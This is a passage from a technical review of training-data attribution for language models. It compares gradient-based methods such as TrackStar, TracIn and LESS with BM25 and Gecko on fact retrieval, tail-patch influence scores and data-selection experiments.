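| Best single checkpoint instead of three | +0.005 ± 0.064 | +0.006 ± 0.022 |
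| End-of-sentence token added to the target | +0.055 ± 0.046 | −0.248 ± 0.038 |

On the pretrained model, unit normalization mattered far more than rescaling. On the fine-tuned model, neither effect on MRR was clearly different from zero, although recall fell by about 0.11 without either one. An earlier preprint, *Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), gives different figures because its main test used facts learned during pretraining. Normalization mattered more there too, with MRR falling from 0.532 to 0.467 without rescaling and to 0.312 without normalization.

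The last row of the table shows how much a single token can matter. Akyürek and colleagues attribute the drop to mT5 having been pretrained to fill several gaps at once, which makes it assign a low probability to an end-of-text token after one answer. The loss gives such an unlikely token a large weight.

TracIn worked best here with only the gradient of the token embeddings. TrackStar leaves out those parameters, which limits how far these results apply to it.

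### Facts, candidate sentences and labels

Chang and colleagues scored all 19.6 million sentences of the T-REx abstracts for every query, instead of using the shortlist of distractors. They used the 8B model that they had pretrained on two passes through C4. On average, only 2.5 of these sentences state a given fact, so a random ranking would put one of them in the top ten for roughly one query in 800,000.

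After removing ambiguous cases, such as countries with several neighbors, they had 1.2 million facts covering 97 relations, and they wrote a prompt for each relation by hand. The test uses a fixed sample of 5,415 facts. To balance rare and common facts, they counted how many C4 documents mention both the subject and the object, then drew 1,000 facts from each of five frequency bands and 415 from a sixth, which covers facts with more than 100,000 such documents. They also capped the number of facts with the same answer and the number that all three of their models got wrong. As a result, the sample is easier than T-REx as a whole, and the 8B model completes about 70% of its prompts correctly, compared with 32.4% overall.

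The labels favor word matching to some extent. If an abstract states a fact, Chang and colleagues count any sentence in it that names both the fact's subject and its object as entailing that fact. They added this rule because the original labels missed many valid sentences, and they acknowledge the bias. A sentence placing Carleton College in Minnesota would not count for the query about the college's country, although a reader could infer the answer from it.

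The model was trained on C4, not on these 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. The scores therefore estimate the effect a sentence would have if the model trained on it, and no method could search these sentences to find where the model actually learned the fact. The comparison between methods is still reasonable, since every method ranks the same sentences with the same model.

Two of the three metrics measure retrieval. Suppose the first entailing sentence appears at rank 1 for one query, rank 4 for another and rank 50 for a third. The MRR is then (1 + 0.25 + 0.02)/3 ≈ 0.42, and recall@10 is 2/3, because two of the three queries have an entailing sentence in the top ten. (In the 2022 benchmark, recall@10 was instead the share of a query's true proponents that reached the top ten, so the recall figures of the two papers are not comparable.)

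### The tail-patch score

Retrieval metrics assume that the most influential sentences are those that state the fact. Chang and colleagues wanted a metric without this assumption, and introduced the tail-patch score. For the Carleton query, it works as follows:

1. Take the ten sentences that the attribution method ranks highest.
2. Load the final checkpoint and record the probability of "USA" after the prompt.
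3. Take one training step on a single retrieved sentence, with all the pretraining settings unchanged.
4. Record the new probability of "USA" and subtract the old one.
5. Return to the original checkpoint and repeat this for the other nine sentences.
6. Average the ten differences, then average over all queries.

A score of +0.90% means that the probability rises by 0.90 percentage points on average, for example from 30.0% to 30.9%.

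Retraining the model once without each of the ten sentences for each of the 5,415 facts could take 54,150 pretraining runs of 187,000 steps each, whereas the tail-patch needs 54,150 single steps for each method. Leaving out a T-REx sentence would also be of little use here, because the model was not trained on the T-REx collection.

The score depends on how many sentences are averaged. TrackStar scores +1.90% for the top sentence alone and +0.90% for the top ten. By subtraction, the sentences ranked 6 to 10 average about +0.62%, so the order within the top ten carries information about influence.

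Two later papers checked the tail-patch against retraining. *LoRIF* (2026) compares it with the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well a method predicts the outputs of models trained on different subsets of the data. The two scores agreed closely across attribution methods, except for RepSim, which compares the model's internal representations instead of gradients. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* uses full retraining and also considers the tail-patch a meaningful measure. Both checks require models small enough to retrain, so they only indirectly support using the tail-patch on an 8B model.

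The tail-patch metric has limitations. It takes one step from the final checkpoint, so it measures the effect of adding a sentence at the end of training. If the model learned a fact early, one more sentence about it may change little, even if similar sentences were essential at the time. The metric also favors gradient methods, because they use gradients at the same checkpoint from which the step starts. To first order, the effect of this step on the query's loss is the one-sided score derived earlier, apart from Adafactor's adjustments to the step size. The ablations do not include this score, although it would probably do well on the tail-patch.

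One cannot compare tail-patch scores between papers without checking the procedure. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) takes one training step on a single batch of the top 128 examples and reports the change in log probability. On that scale, a rise in probability from 30.0% to 30.9% would be +0.03.

### Adding one correction at a time

All rows in this table use loss gradients and the 8B model. $R$ is built from the candidate sentences alone except in the last row.

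| Corrections | MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | 0.114 | +0.35% |
| Unit normalization | 0.266 | 0.358 | +0.65% |
| Unit normalization and $R$ | 0.290 | 0.399 | +0.85% |
| Unit normalization and $V$ | 0.300 | 0.413 | +0.71% |
| Unit normalization, $R$ and $V$ | 0.295 | 0.406 | +0.87% |
| Unit normalization, task-specific $R$ and $V$ (TrackStar) | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% |

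Unit normalization has by far the largest effect, quadrupling the MRR and nearly doubling the tail-patch score. This agrees with the 2022 result for the pretrained model, even though the two experiments used different architectures, layers and numbers of candidates.

Adding $V$ to unit normalization raises the MRR by 0.034, and adding $R$ raises it by 0.024. Using both gives an MRR of 0.295, below the 0.324 expected if the gains were additive. Adding $R$ when $V$ is already in use lowers the MRR by 0.005, while adding $V$ when $R$ is already in use raises it by 0.005. Some overlap is expected because both rescale gradients by their typical size, as the earlier derivation showed.

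$R$ and $V$ overlap less on the tail-patch score. With unit normalization, $V$ alone gives +0.71%, $R$ alone gives +0.85%, and the two together give +0.87%. Chang and colleagues describe the three variants as fairly similar, which is true of retrieval. But on the tail-patch score, their own measure of influence, $R$ accounts for most of the gain. Removing $V$ from the full method barely lowers the score, while removing $R$ lowers it by 0.16 percentage points.

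Chang and colleagues give no error bars, and all the rows come from one trained model. As a rough bound, the choice of facts gives each MRR a standard error of at most 0.007, because it is an average of 5,415 numbers between 0 and 1. The jump from 0.064 to 0.266 and the last step from 0.295 to 0.365 are far larger than this, but the differences between 0.290, 0.295 and 0.300 are not. These small differences recur when the facts are split by whether the model predicts them correctly. In both groups, $V$ has an MRR 0.009 higher than $R$, and adding $R$ to $V$ lowers the MRR by 0.005. The differences may therefore be real for these prompts, but they are too small to justify a choice between $V$ and $R$. The split does not measure how much the results would change with another training run or another random projection.

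The wording of the prompts causes more variation. Chang and colleagues tested two other sets of templates, replacing, for example, "was born in the city of:" with "was born in" or "The birthplace of … is". TrackStar's MRR was 0.331 and 0.299 with these templates, compared with 0.365 with the originals. This spread is almost as large as the gain from the task-specific $R$. They ran only the full method, not the ablations, on the other templates.

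The table has no row with $V$ but without unit normalization, so it does not show whether rescaling could provide some of the benefit of normalization by shrinking outliers. Chang and colleagues say that removing normalization from other variants also confirmed its importance, but they give no figures for these sentences. Their test of TRAK's margin with token-level weighting, which amounts to using the loss gradient, may fill part of the gap. If the other settings were TRAK's, its MRR of 0.122 is the score for $R$ without $V$ or normalization, and adding normalization to $R$ would more than double the MRR to 0.290.

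The ablations also don't include the task-specific $R$ without $V$. $V$ adds little to the ordinary $R$, so it may be unnecessary in the full method. That comparison would be useful because dividing by $\sqrt V$ before projection is awkward and requires the optimizer's state.

The results for $V$ come from Adafactor, which stores a compressed estimate of the second moments. $V$ might help more with Adam, which stores them in full. The tail-patch also depends on the optimizer. Adafactor keeps no momentum in this setup, so the direction of the extra step comes only from the retrieved sentence and the stored second moments. With Adam, the step would also include momentum from the last pretraining batches.

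None of the variants came close to BM25's MRR of 0.592 at finding entailing sentences, although the sentences BM25 retrieved raised the probability of the answer by less than TrackStar's did.

### The task-specific autocorrelation matrix

The largest improvement after unit normalization comes from changing what $R$ contains. Chang and colleagues use the mixture $\lambda R_{\text{eval}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}}$ to suppress the wording of the prompt template. A matrix built only from Wikipedia sentences does not specifically suppress this wording, because the wording is common in the queries but rare in Wikipedia.

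An example with three directions shows why they use a mixture. The numbers are invented. Suppose that one direction corresponds to the template wording, another to names of colleges, and a third hardly occurs in the queries at all. All three have strength 1 in $R_{\text{train}}$, and their strengths in $R_{\text{eval}}$ are 100, 0.1 and 0.001. A match along a direction gets a weight of one over the direction's strength in $R$:

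| Direction | $R_{\text{train}}$ only | $R_{\text{eval}}$ only | Mixture, $\lambda=0.90$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template wording | 1 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Names of colleges | 1 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Almost absent from the queries | 1 | 1,000 | 9.9 |

$R_{\text{eval}}$ alone suppresses the template but gives a very large weight to the direction that the queries barely use, where any match is probably noise. The mixture still suppresses the template, but $R_{\text{train}}$ limits this weight. $R_{\text{eval}}$ is also a sum with one term per query, so in a block of 4,096 dimensions it has no inverse with fewer than 4,096 queries.

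Chang and colleagues choose $\lambda$ using the singular values of the two matrices, which measure the strength of their main directions. They set it so that the 1,000th largest singular value of $\lambda R_{\text{eval}}$ is about equal to that of $(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}}$. The queries dominate the mixture above this point, and the candidate sentences below it. For the Wikipedia sentences this gives $\lambda=0.90$. They tried 0.50, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999, and report that their choice also worked well in practice. They leave open how many directions it is best to suppress.

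The change raises the MRR from 0.295 to 0.365 and recall@10 from 0.406 to 0.496, but the tail-patch score only from +0.87% to +0.90%. So the sentences that the new matrix removes from the top ten raise the answer's probability nearly as much as their replacements. This may be because a sentence that resembles the template and ends with a country makes country names more likely after the prompt, even if it has nothing to do with Carleton College. Suppressing such sentences helps someone looking for the source of a fact, but someone asking why the model answers prompts of this form with a country would want to see them.

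The gain may also be smaller for a new user, because Chang and colleagues built $R_{\text{eval}}$ from the same queries they used for testing. This doesn't reveal which sentences are entailing, but it fits the matrix closely to the test set. They note that any set of texts, not only the queries, can define what should count for less. They describe the loss from using the ordinary $R$ instead as slight, but MRR falls by about a fifth.

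### From 300 distractors to 19.6 million sentences

Testing on a small candidate set can hide how poorly a method performs on a full corpus, as TRAK's results show. Park and colleagues evaluated TRAK on the 2022 benchmark with a 300-million-parameter model and 300 distractors per query. When Chang and colleagues replicated that setting, TRAK had an MRR of 0.401. On all 19.6 million sentences, its MRR was 0.001 and its tail-patch score was −0.02%.

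The size of the corpus makes such a collapse less surprising. An entailing sentence that outscores 99% of all other sentences would rank about fourth among 300 distractors, but among 19.6 million sentences, about 196,000 would rank above it. To reach the top ten there, it would have to outscore all but about one sentence in two million. A method could therefore have an MRR of 0.401 on the small set and still be useless for searching a corpus.

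Outliers make the problem worse. If one sentence in 10,000 has a gradient so long that it scores highly for every query, a random sample of 300 would contain such a sentence only about 3% of the time, but the full collection would contain almost 2,000. Without unit normalization, they could fill the top ranks for every query. Chang and colleagues blame TRAK's failure mainly on the missing normalization and the weighting of whole examples instead of tokens. The simplest variant in the ablation table, which uses loss gradients and no corrections, still had an MRR of 0.064.

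An MRR of 0.001 is much better than chance, which would give an MRR close to 0.000001. TRAK found an entailing sentence in the top ten for perhaps five of the 5,415 facts, while a random ranking would most likely have found none. The gradients evidently contain some information about the facts, but too little to rank entailing sentences above millions of others.

### Projection size

A longer list of candidates also requires a more precise random projection. At $d=65{,}536$, the typical error for two perpendicular gradients of unit length is about 0.004. If the errors are roughly normal, the largest among 300 unrelated sentences will be about 0.011, and the largest among 19.6 million about 0.021. An entailing sentence whose true cosine with the query is 0.015 would usually rank above the unrelated sentences in the small set, but not in the large one. At $d=4{,}096$, the largest error among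 19.6 million sentences would be about 0.084. These figures are for a plain projection without $R$. The two-sided projection takes less compute but is less precise.

Chang and colleagues varied $d$ by shortening the projected gradient of every layer block. Both the MRR and the tail-patch score rose with $d$. The gains had begun to level off by 65,536 dimensions for the 154M and 1B models, but not for the 8B model. The figures in the ablation table are therefore probably lower than the same methods could reach with more memory. The ranking could also change, since $V$ acts before projection and part of its benefit may come from protecting small gradient entries against projection error. Chang and colleagues do not report the ablations at other sizes.

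Park and colleagues found that TRAK can get worse if the projection dimension $d$ is too large. Chang and colleagues think their $d$ is far below that limit because their gradients cover so many parameters. They also suspect that attributing facts requires more dimensions than other tasks might, because the projected gradients must distinguish a very large number of people, places and works.

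## Retrieval from a whole pretraining corpus

After the Wikipedia tests, Chang and colleagues repeated the search over C4, the 8B model's pretraining corpus. They used the same 5,415 facts with the true answer as the target, and scored all 365 million documents for every query without first filtering them by keyword. This takes about two trillion dot products, which require much less computation than the document gradients. Computing the gradients takes a forward and a backward pass over 160 billion tokens, roughly half the computation of the pretraining run, which went through the same text twice.

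### Labels from a classifier

C4 documents are not labeled with the facts they state, so Chang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter T5 model fine-tuned to classify whether one text entails another. The model scores each three-sentence window of a document against the fact, and the document counts as entailing the fact if its best window scores at least 0.5. Long documents have more windows, so they have more chances to be counted by mistake.

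To check the classifier, the researchers judged 100 documents it had marked as entailing the fact and 100 it had not, without seeing its labels. They report 13% false positives and 11% false negatives. Of the errors, 54% were borderline cases, in which a document implies the fact without strictly stating it.

These rates can't apply to every document in C4. If an irrelevant document had a 13% chance of being marked as a hit, about three quarters of lists of ten irrelevant documents would contain an apparent hit, but the weakest method had one in only 1.5% of its lists. The 13% is better understood as the share of marked documents that don't state the fact. Even if 13% of the first hits for BM25, the word-matching formula, were wrong, its MRR would fall only from 0.687 to about 0.60. False negatives are harder to bound because they probably cluster among near misses, which every reasonable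 method retrieves. The absolute scores below are therefore less certain than the order of the methods.

| Ranking by | Tail-patch | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of gradients | +0.04% | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Cosine of gradients | +1.95% | 0.252 | 0.393 |
| TrackStar | +2.11% | 0.338 | 0.515 |
| Gecko | +0.54% | 0.636 | 0.826 |
| BM25 | +0.83% | 0.687 | 0.845 |

Gecko is a text-embedding model that maps texts with related meanings to nearby vectors. Like BM25, it uses no information about the 8B model.

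All three gradient methods in the table divide by $\sqrt V$, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of this second-moment correction. The Wikipedia ablations left open whether dividing by $\sqrt V$ could replace unit normalization by shrinking outliers. On C4 it could not, since the method with $V$ but without normalization mostly failed.

Normalization raised the tail-patch score about fiftyfold on C4 but only nearly doubled it on Wikipedia. Document length is a likely reason, since C4 documents range from short passages to 2,048 tokens, while the Wikipedia candidates are all single sentences. Adding the mixed $R$ raised the MRR by a third but the tail-patch score by only 8%. Chang and colleagues did not run an ordinary $R$ on C4, so it is unclear how much of this gain comes from the query gradients in the mixture.

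### Stating a fact and changing a prediction

BM25 keyword search has twice TrackStar's MRR, but the documents TrackStar retrieves raise the answer's probability 2.5 times as much as those BM25 retrieves. For someone who only wants a document that states the fact, BM25 is better and takes far less compute.

The Wikipedia sentences allow a cleaner comparison, because their labels identify the sentences that state each fact. This table shows the tail-patch scores:

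| Sentences | Top ten | Top one | Top ten, model right | Top ten, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled as stating the fact | +0.52% | +0.89% | +0.32% | +1.10% |
| BM25 | +0.41% | +0.81% | +0.30% | +0.66% |
| Gecko | +0.31% | +0.94% | +0.21% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | +0.90% | +1.90% | +0.69% | +1.42% |

On average, only 2.5 sentences state a given fact, so most of BM25's top ten usually don't state it, which lowers BM25's average score. The labeled sentences don't have this disadvantage, yet they still score well below TrackStar's. The gap is just as large for the top sentence alone. It also persists under the two other sets of prompt templates, where the labeled sentences score +0.55% and +0.39% and TrackStar's score +1.16% and +0.79%.

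### What the retrieved documents contain

Chang and colleagues sorted TrackStar's top ten C4 documents for each query by whether they state the fact, name both the subject and the answer without stating the fact, name only one of the two, or name neither. They matched names as strings and counted a single shared word, such as a surname, as a partial match. For facts whose subject and answer occur together in 100 to 1,000 C4 documents, close to 40% of the retrieved documents state the fact, and another 40% match at least part of one name. Across all queries, 62% of the retrieved documents contain at least part of the answer. Some of these matches must be accidental, because words like "United" are common on the web. The paper gives no match rate for random documents.

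Many of the partial matches could support a guess at the answer. For "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of: Addis Ababa", the top document is a biography of Alemayehu G. Mariam, a political scientist in California who writes about Ethiopia. The second is a one-line comment on an Alemayehu Eshete song with "Addis Ababa" in its title. Neither document mentions Shumye, but both connect his first name with Ethiopia. The top document for "Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney" explains that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. It repeats the wording of the relation, which the mixed $R$ should partly suppress, but it also gives a useful example of a place name built from a person's surname.

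Other documents give a fact from which a reader could infer the answer. For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, TrackStar returned a genealogical entry that gives his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. A few results have no visible connection to the query. For "Cadillac was formed in the city of: Detroit", the top document was an announcement for a podcast about the film *Happy Gilmore*.

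The same search can trace wrong answers. The 8B model gets 1,592 of the 5,415 facts wrong, and Chang and colleagues searched C4 again with these wrong answers as the targets. For 28.5% of these answers, at least one of the top ten documents supports the model's answer, although only 7.1% of all retrieved documents do. Many of the supported answers were acceptable. For example, the model places Victoria Park in the United Kingdom, while the reference answer is Australia, and both countries have a Victoria Park. For most of the other answers, the retrieved documents were partial matches, as expected if the model was guessing from names and common associations.

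They also released retrievals for commonsense questions, arithmetic and story summaries. For these tasks they used the ordinary $R$, because they consider the choice of which task features to suppress subjective. For arithmetic, the top documents mostly contain calculations and similar problems, yet the model solves only 1.6% of the word problems. So retrieving documents on the right subject is weak evidence that the model learned a skill from them.

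### Why documents that state the fact move the model less

A document that doesn't state the fact can still raise the probability of the correct answer by shifting the model's prior. The probability of "USA" after the Carleton prompt depends partly on what the model has learned about Carleton and partly on how likely it is to output "USA" for any prompt that asks for a country. A page about another American college can strengthen that general tendency, and the tail-patch score includes the full increase because it is measured on only one prompt. A control prompt would separate the two effects. If the same training step also made "USA" more likely for a university in Toronto, the document would have strengthened the general tendency rather than the association with Carleton. Chang and colleagues report no such control, though it would add little computation to each step.

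Saturation probably also contributes, because a sentence produces little gradient once the model predicts its fact with high probability. The loss weights each token's gradient by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose the model predicts "USA" with $p=0.95$ in a sentence about Carleton and with $p=0.2$ in a sentence about an obscure college, so the weights are 0.05 and 0.8. Even if the Carleton token's gradient had three times the dot product with the query's gradient before this weighting, training on the other sentence would raise the answer's probability about five times as much.

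The split between facts the model gets right and facts it gets wrong supports this explanation. The labeled sentences score 3.4 times as high for facts the model gets wrong as for facts it gets right, compared with 2.2 times for BM25's sentences and 2.1 times for TrackStar's. As a result, TrackStar's sentences score 2.2 times as high as the labeled ones for facts the model gets right, but only 1.3 times as high for facts it gets wrong. In percentage points, however, TrackStar's lead barely changes (0.37 and 0.32), so saturation is unlikely to account for all of it.

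Noise in the method can push entailing documents down the ranking and let in the podcast about *Happy Gilmore*, which lowers the MRR. Some of this noise comes from compression, since the 8B model's scores were still rising with the number of projected dimensions. In a small retraining test by Quirke and colleagues, TrackStar's scores agreed only weakly with the measured effects of training examples. But noise can't explain why the retrieved documents raise the answer's probability more than labeled sentences do, because replacing influential documents with random ones would lower the tail-patch score.

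BM25 and Gecko, which have no access to the model, probably score lower partly because the metric is biased toward gradient methods. The dot product has access to the right gradients but scores only +0.04%, so that access is not enough to do well. Its low score isn't evidence that the metric is unbiased, though, because Adafactor limits the size of an update, which favors methods that ignore gradient length.

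Chang and colleagues note that Park and colleagues saw a similar pattern when fine-tuning a model on facts, which makes it less likely that the split exists only in this metric. The factor of 2.5 over BM25 is harder to interpret, because it comes from one more training step on text the model has already seen twice.

### Larger and better-trained models

As models improve, influential sentences are more likely to state the fact. On the Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's MRR rose with model size, across models of 154 million, one billion and eight billion parameters, and during each model's pretraining. Chang and colleagues conclude that more capable models rely more on text that states a fact.

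A simpler possible explanation is that a weak model barely distinguishes Carleton from other colleges. Its gradients then couldn't distinguish them either, and retrieval would fail whatever text the model had learned from. The smallest model completes 16.3% of all the prompts correctly and the largest 32.4%, so they do differ in how many entities they have learned about. Compression is a less likely cause, because the two smaller models' scores had begun to level off at the projection size used.

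The tail-patch scores of the labeled sentences don't depend on what TrackStar retrieves, so they could help distinguish between these explanations. If larger models rely more on stated facts, these scores should approach TrackStar's as models grow. Chang and colleagues report them only for the 8B model, where the gap remains wide.

### Later uses on open models

Repeating the C4 search requires the full training corpus and a lot of computation and storage. The Bergson library of Quirke and colleagues reduces the storage by scoring documents as it computes their gradients and keeping only the scores. This avoids the 87 TB index, but users have to process the corpus again for every new set of queries. For models too large to retrain, the library can also measure MRR and recall on a synthetic set of facts.

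Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, used Bergson's TrackStar to trace skills rather than facts in OLMo 3 7B, an open model with public training data from the research institute Ai2. Their queries came from SocialIQA (reasoning about people's feelings and intentions), ARC-Challenge (science questions), and the social science and STEM parts of MMLU.

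| | TrackStar on C4 | TrackStar in Bergson | OLMo 3 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output function | loss | loss | loss |
| Second moments | Adafactor | Adam | not stated |
| Unit normalization | whole gradient | available as an option | each module separately, as the formula is written |
| $R$ | mixed | mixed | mixed |
| Documents scored | 365 million | depends on the user | 5.68 million of 1.26 billion |

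TrackStar's original normalization lets modules (here, weight matrices) with larger corrected gradients count for more in the score, while normalizing each module separately would give them all equal weight. Matlin and colleagues also took the query gradients from the instruction-tuned version of the model, which follows the test prompts more reliably, and the document gradients from the base version. They averaged the query gradients for each benchmark, so every document received one score per benchmark.

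They considered the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret, so they divided the corpus into 576 bins by topic and format, sampled up to 10,000 documents from each, and averaged the scores within each bin. Averaging 10,000 scores reduces independent noise by a factor of 100, but it doesn't remove a bias shared by all documents in a bin, such as one caused by a format that resembles the test questions.

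Matlin and colleagues standardized the bin averages for each benchmark and then compared the four profiles. SocialIQA's profile correlated with the other three at only 0.06 to 0.22, while those three correlated with each other at 0.53 or more. The researchers infer that social reasoning depends on different parts of the corpus, especially literary and conversational text.

One bin, customer-support text about literature, strongly affects this result. It scores +16.0 standard deviations for SocialIQA, which accounts for 44% of the variance in that profile ($16^2/576$). The published figures imply that leaving it out would raise SocialIQA's correlations with the other benchmarks to about 0.35 to 0.37, so SocialIQA would still differ from them, but much less. The same bin accounts for 0.75 of the 0.91 points by which SocialIQA's score for literature as a topic exceeds ARC-Challenge's.

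The bin is also tiny, with about 34,000 documents and less than 0.001% of the tokens in the deduplicated corpus. Because small bins make up as much of the sample as large ones, the scores estimate the influence of a typical document in a bin, not how much the bin contributed to the finished model. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace* (2026) cautions that the results are not a recipe for improving social reasoning by adding more literature.

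As a causal check, Matlin and colleagues made the model unlearn either the highest-scoring documents in each topic or random documents from the same topic, and compared how much accuracy fell. On SocialIQA, unlearning the high-scoring documents reduced accuracy by a median of 1.60 percentage points more than unlearning random ones. The difference was small for MMLU's STEM questions (0.20 points) and not statistically significant for its social science questions. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning random documents reduced accuracy slightly more.

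Unlearning takes new gradient steps against the selected documents rather than leaving them out of training. Because the documents are selected for how well their gradients align with the benchmark's, unlearning favors gradient methods for the same reason as the tail-patch. The null and reversed results are informative because they occurred despite this advantage. A revised version of the paper by Matlin and colleagues adds two other open models, Comma v0.1 7B and DCLM-Baseline-7B. Unlearning was again selective on both, but the map of influential bins differed between training corpora.

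## Experiments that select data and retrain

Data-selection experiments test attribution scores by changing the data a model is trained on, whereas unlearning changes a model that has already been trained. Researchers rank a pool of candidate examples by how similar their gradients are to those of a target task, train a model on the top few percent, and measure its accuracy on the task. The control is a second model trained on the same number of random examples.

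If the first model does better, the selected set was useful, but this is much weaker evidence that the individual scores are right. Suppose that the scores and the examples' true usefulness are normally distributed, with a correlation of only 0.2. The top 5% by score average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean score, so their average usefulness is 0.2 × 2.06 ≈ 0.41 standard deviations above the mean. Over thousands of examples this can be a clear advantage, yet about a third of the selected examples are less useful than the average candidate. Scores this noisy could select good training data without reliably identifying the source of a particular answer.

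### LESS on three benchmarks

Xia and colleagues tested LESS on about 270,000 instructions with answers, drawn from four collections. FLAN V2 and CoT are adapted from older language-processing datasets and have short answers, while Dolly and Open Assistant contain longer answers that people wrote from scratch. The targets were MMLU, TydiQA (questions about a given passage, in nine languages) and BBH (reasoning tasks that call for step-by-step answers). A small set of examples defines each target, with 285 for MMLU, 69 for BBH and 9 for TydiQA.

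For each benchmark, LESS keeps the top 5% of the pool, about 13,500 examples, and Xia and colleagues train new LoRA adapters on them for four epochs. They ran the main experiment three times, each time with a different warm-up sample and therefore a different selection. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Training data | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 46.4 | 38.3 | 43.4 |
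| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| 5% by hidden-state similarity | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 | 42.8 |
| 5% by BM25 | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 | 46.7 |
| 5% by LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 | 49.3 |
| All data | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 | 49.6 |

LESS beat random selection by 2.6 to 3.7 points, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7 across runs. Training on the 5% of the data it selected worked almost as well on average as training on the full dataset, but did better only on TydiQA. With Mistral-7B, a stronger model, LESS beat the full dataset on all three benchmarks. But Mistral's MMLU accuracy was 61.8 after training on the LESS data and 62.4 without fine-tuning, so training on even a good selection from this pool does not always help.

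Xia and colleagues also used the target examples to choose the best of the four epochs, which could bias the results when there are only nine examples. They report that this did not affect comparisons between methods.

### Cosine against dot product

Unit normalization made the largest difference among the corrections that Xia and colleagues tested. They repeated the selection with dot products instead of cosines:

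| Benchmark | Score, dot product | Score, cosine | Completion length, dot product | Completion length, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 47.3 | 50.2 | 11.3 tokens | 15.1 tokens |
| TydiQA | 52.3 | 56.2 | 19.7 tokens | 44.4 tokens |
| BBH | 37.4 | 41.5 | 19.0 tokens | 101.2 tokens |

Random data has a mean completion length of 105.4 tokens. Without normalization, LESS scored an average of 45.7, slightly below random data, so its whole advantage in this experiment depended on cosine similarity.

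Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to length, because a model trained only on short answers does not learn to write long ones. This is plausible for BBH, where the examples selected by dot product contained less than a fifth as much answer text as the same number selected by cosine. Length explains less on MMLU, where selecting by cosine gave completions only four tokens longer but still gained 2.9 points. That gain must come mainly from better short examples, which would fit the noise model described earlier, in which short examples reach the top of a dot-product ranking by chance. A control with random examples of matching length would show how much of the gain comes from length alone, but Xia and colleagues do not report one.

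### Adam updates against plain gradients

The evidence for the optimizer correction is weaker. Xia and colleagues compared representing a training example by its plain gradient (as for SGD), by the sign of each gradient entry, and by the full Adam update. They warmed up the model on the whole pool instead of 5% of it, then again selected 5% for the final training. The last row comes from a separate test of projection size, in which they ran nominally the same Adam configuration with a single seed.

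| Score | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random data | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| Plain gradient (SGD) | 50.9 | 58.1 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| Sign of the gradient | 49.7 | 54.8 | 39.0 | 47.8 |
| Adam update | 51.6 | 57.9 | 41.9 | 50.5 |
| Adam update, single-seed test | 51.1 | 56.6 | 41.3 | 49.7 |

Adam beats plain gradients by 0.8 points on average. Most of that comes from BBH, where Adam's 1.9-point lead corresponds to about 17 of 920 test questions, and plain gradients did slightly better on TydiQA. Xia and colleagues report running three trials per experiment but give no standard deviations or number of seeds for this comparison. The advantage could easily be noise, because the two Adam results differ from each other by as much as Adam differs from plain gradients.

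It is also unclear whether the plain-gradient scores were cosines. Xia and colleagues refer to the original TracIn formula, which is a dot product, but they also describe the variant as the analogous form of their algorithm, which uses cosines. They seem to have used cosines, since unnormalized LESS averaged 45.7 and the longer warm-up raised the cosine version's average by only 1.2 points, so a dot product probably would not have reached 49.7. If they did use dot products, the comparison changed both the normalization and the optimizer correction, and the correction helps even less than the comparison suggests.

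The sign-based scores are easier to interpret because every sign vector has the same length before projection, which removes the problem with long gradients. This variant still did worse than plain gradients on every benchmark, perhaps because it gives a parameter with a tiny, noisy gradient the same weight as any other. A crude approximation to Adam can therefore be worse than ignoring the optimizer. None of the variants divides by $\sqrt V$ without also adding momentum, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the second-moment correction.

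Skipping the warm-up also meant replacing Adam updates with plain gradients. Models trained on data selected with the original Llama-2-7B averaged 46.2, no better than random selection, while those trained on data selected after a warm-up on 5%, 25% and 100% of the pool averaged 49.3, 49.9 and 50.5. In the SGD result above, plain gradients after the full warm-up averaged 49.7, so the warm-up alone accounts for 3.5 of the 4.3 points gained by making both changes. Adapting the model to the data therefore seems to matter much more than correcting for Adam.

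Part of that gain probably comes from more checkpoints, since LESS adds up scores from four. With a single checkpoint from the 5% warm-up, the average was 47.8 instead of 49.3.

### Scores from another model

Data selected with one model's gradients can also help another model. When Xia and colleagues used Llama-2-7B's gradients to select data for Llama-2-13B, the larger model averaged 54.0 on the three benchmarks, compared with 53.1 when its own gradients were used. Mistral-7B averaged 59.4 whether the data was selected with Llama-2-7B's gradients or its own. If better accuracy meant that the scores described the trained model more faithfully, each model's own gradients should have worked better. The scores seem to be useful mostly because they contain information about the examples and the task, which similar models share.

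Data selected with one model does not always help another. In single-seed tests on TydiQA, data selected with the smallest Pythia model (14 million parameters) raised the score of a 12-billion-parameter Pythia to 17.7, from 14.9 with random data, although the small model itself scored zero. But Llama-2-7B scored between 48.7 and 53.0 when trained on data selected with Pythia models, compared with 52.7 when trained on random data.

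*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a position paper without new experiments, gives a broader reason to separate usefulness from past influence. A document that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it, and a document that had no effect early on may become useful after the model has learned the prerequisites. If training on selected data improves a model, that therefore doesn't confirm an account of what an earlier model learned from. It also doesn't confirm the reason for selecting the data, which may have helped in some other way.

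### Gradient similarity at other budgets and on other data

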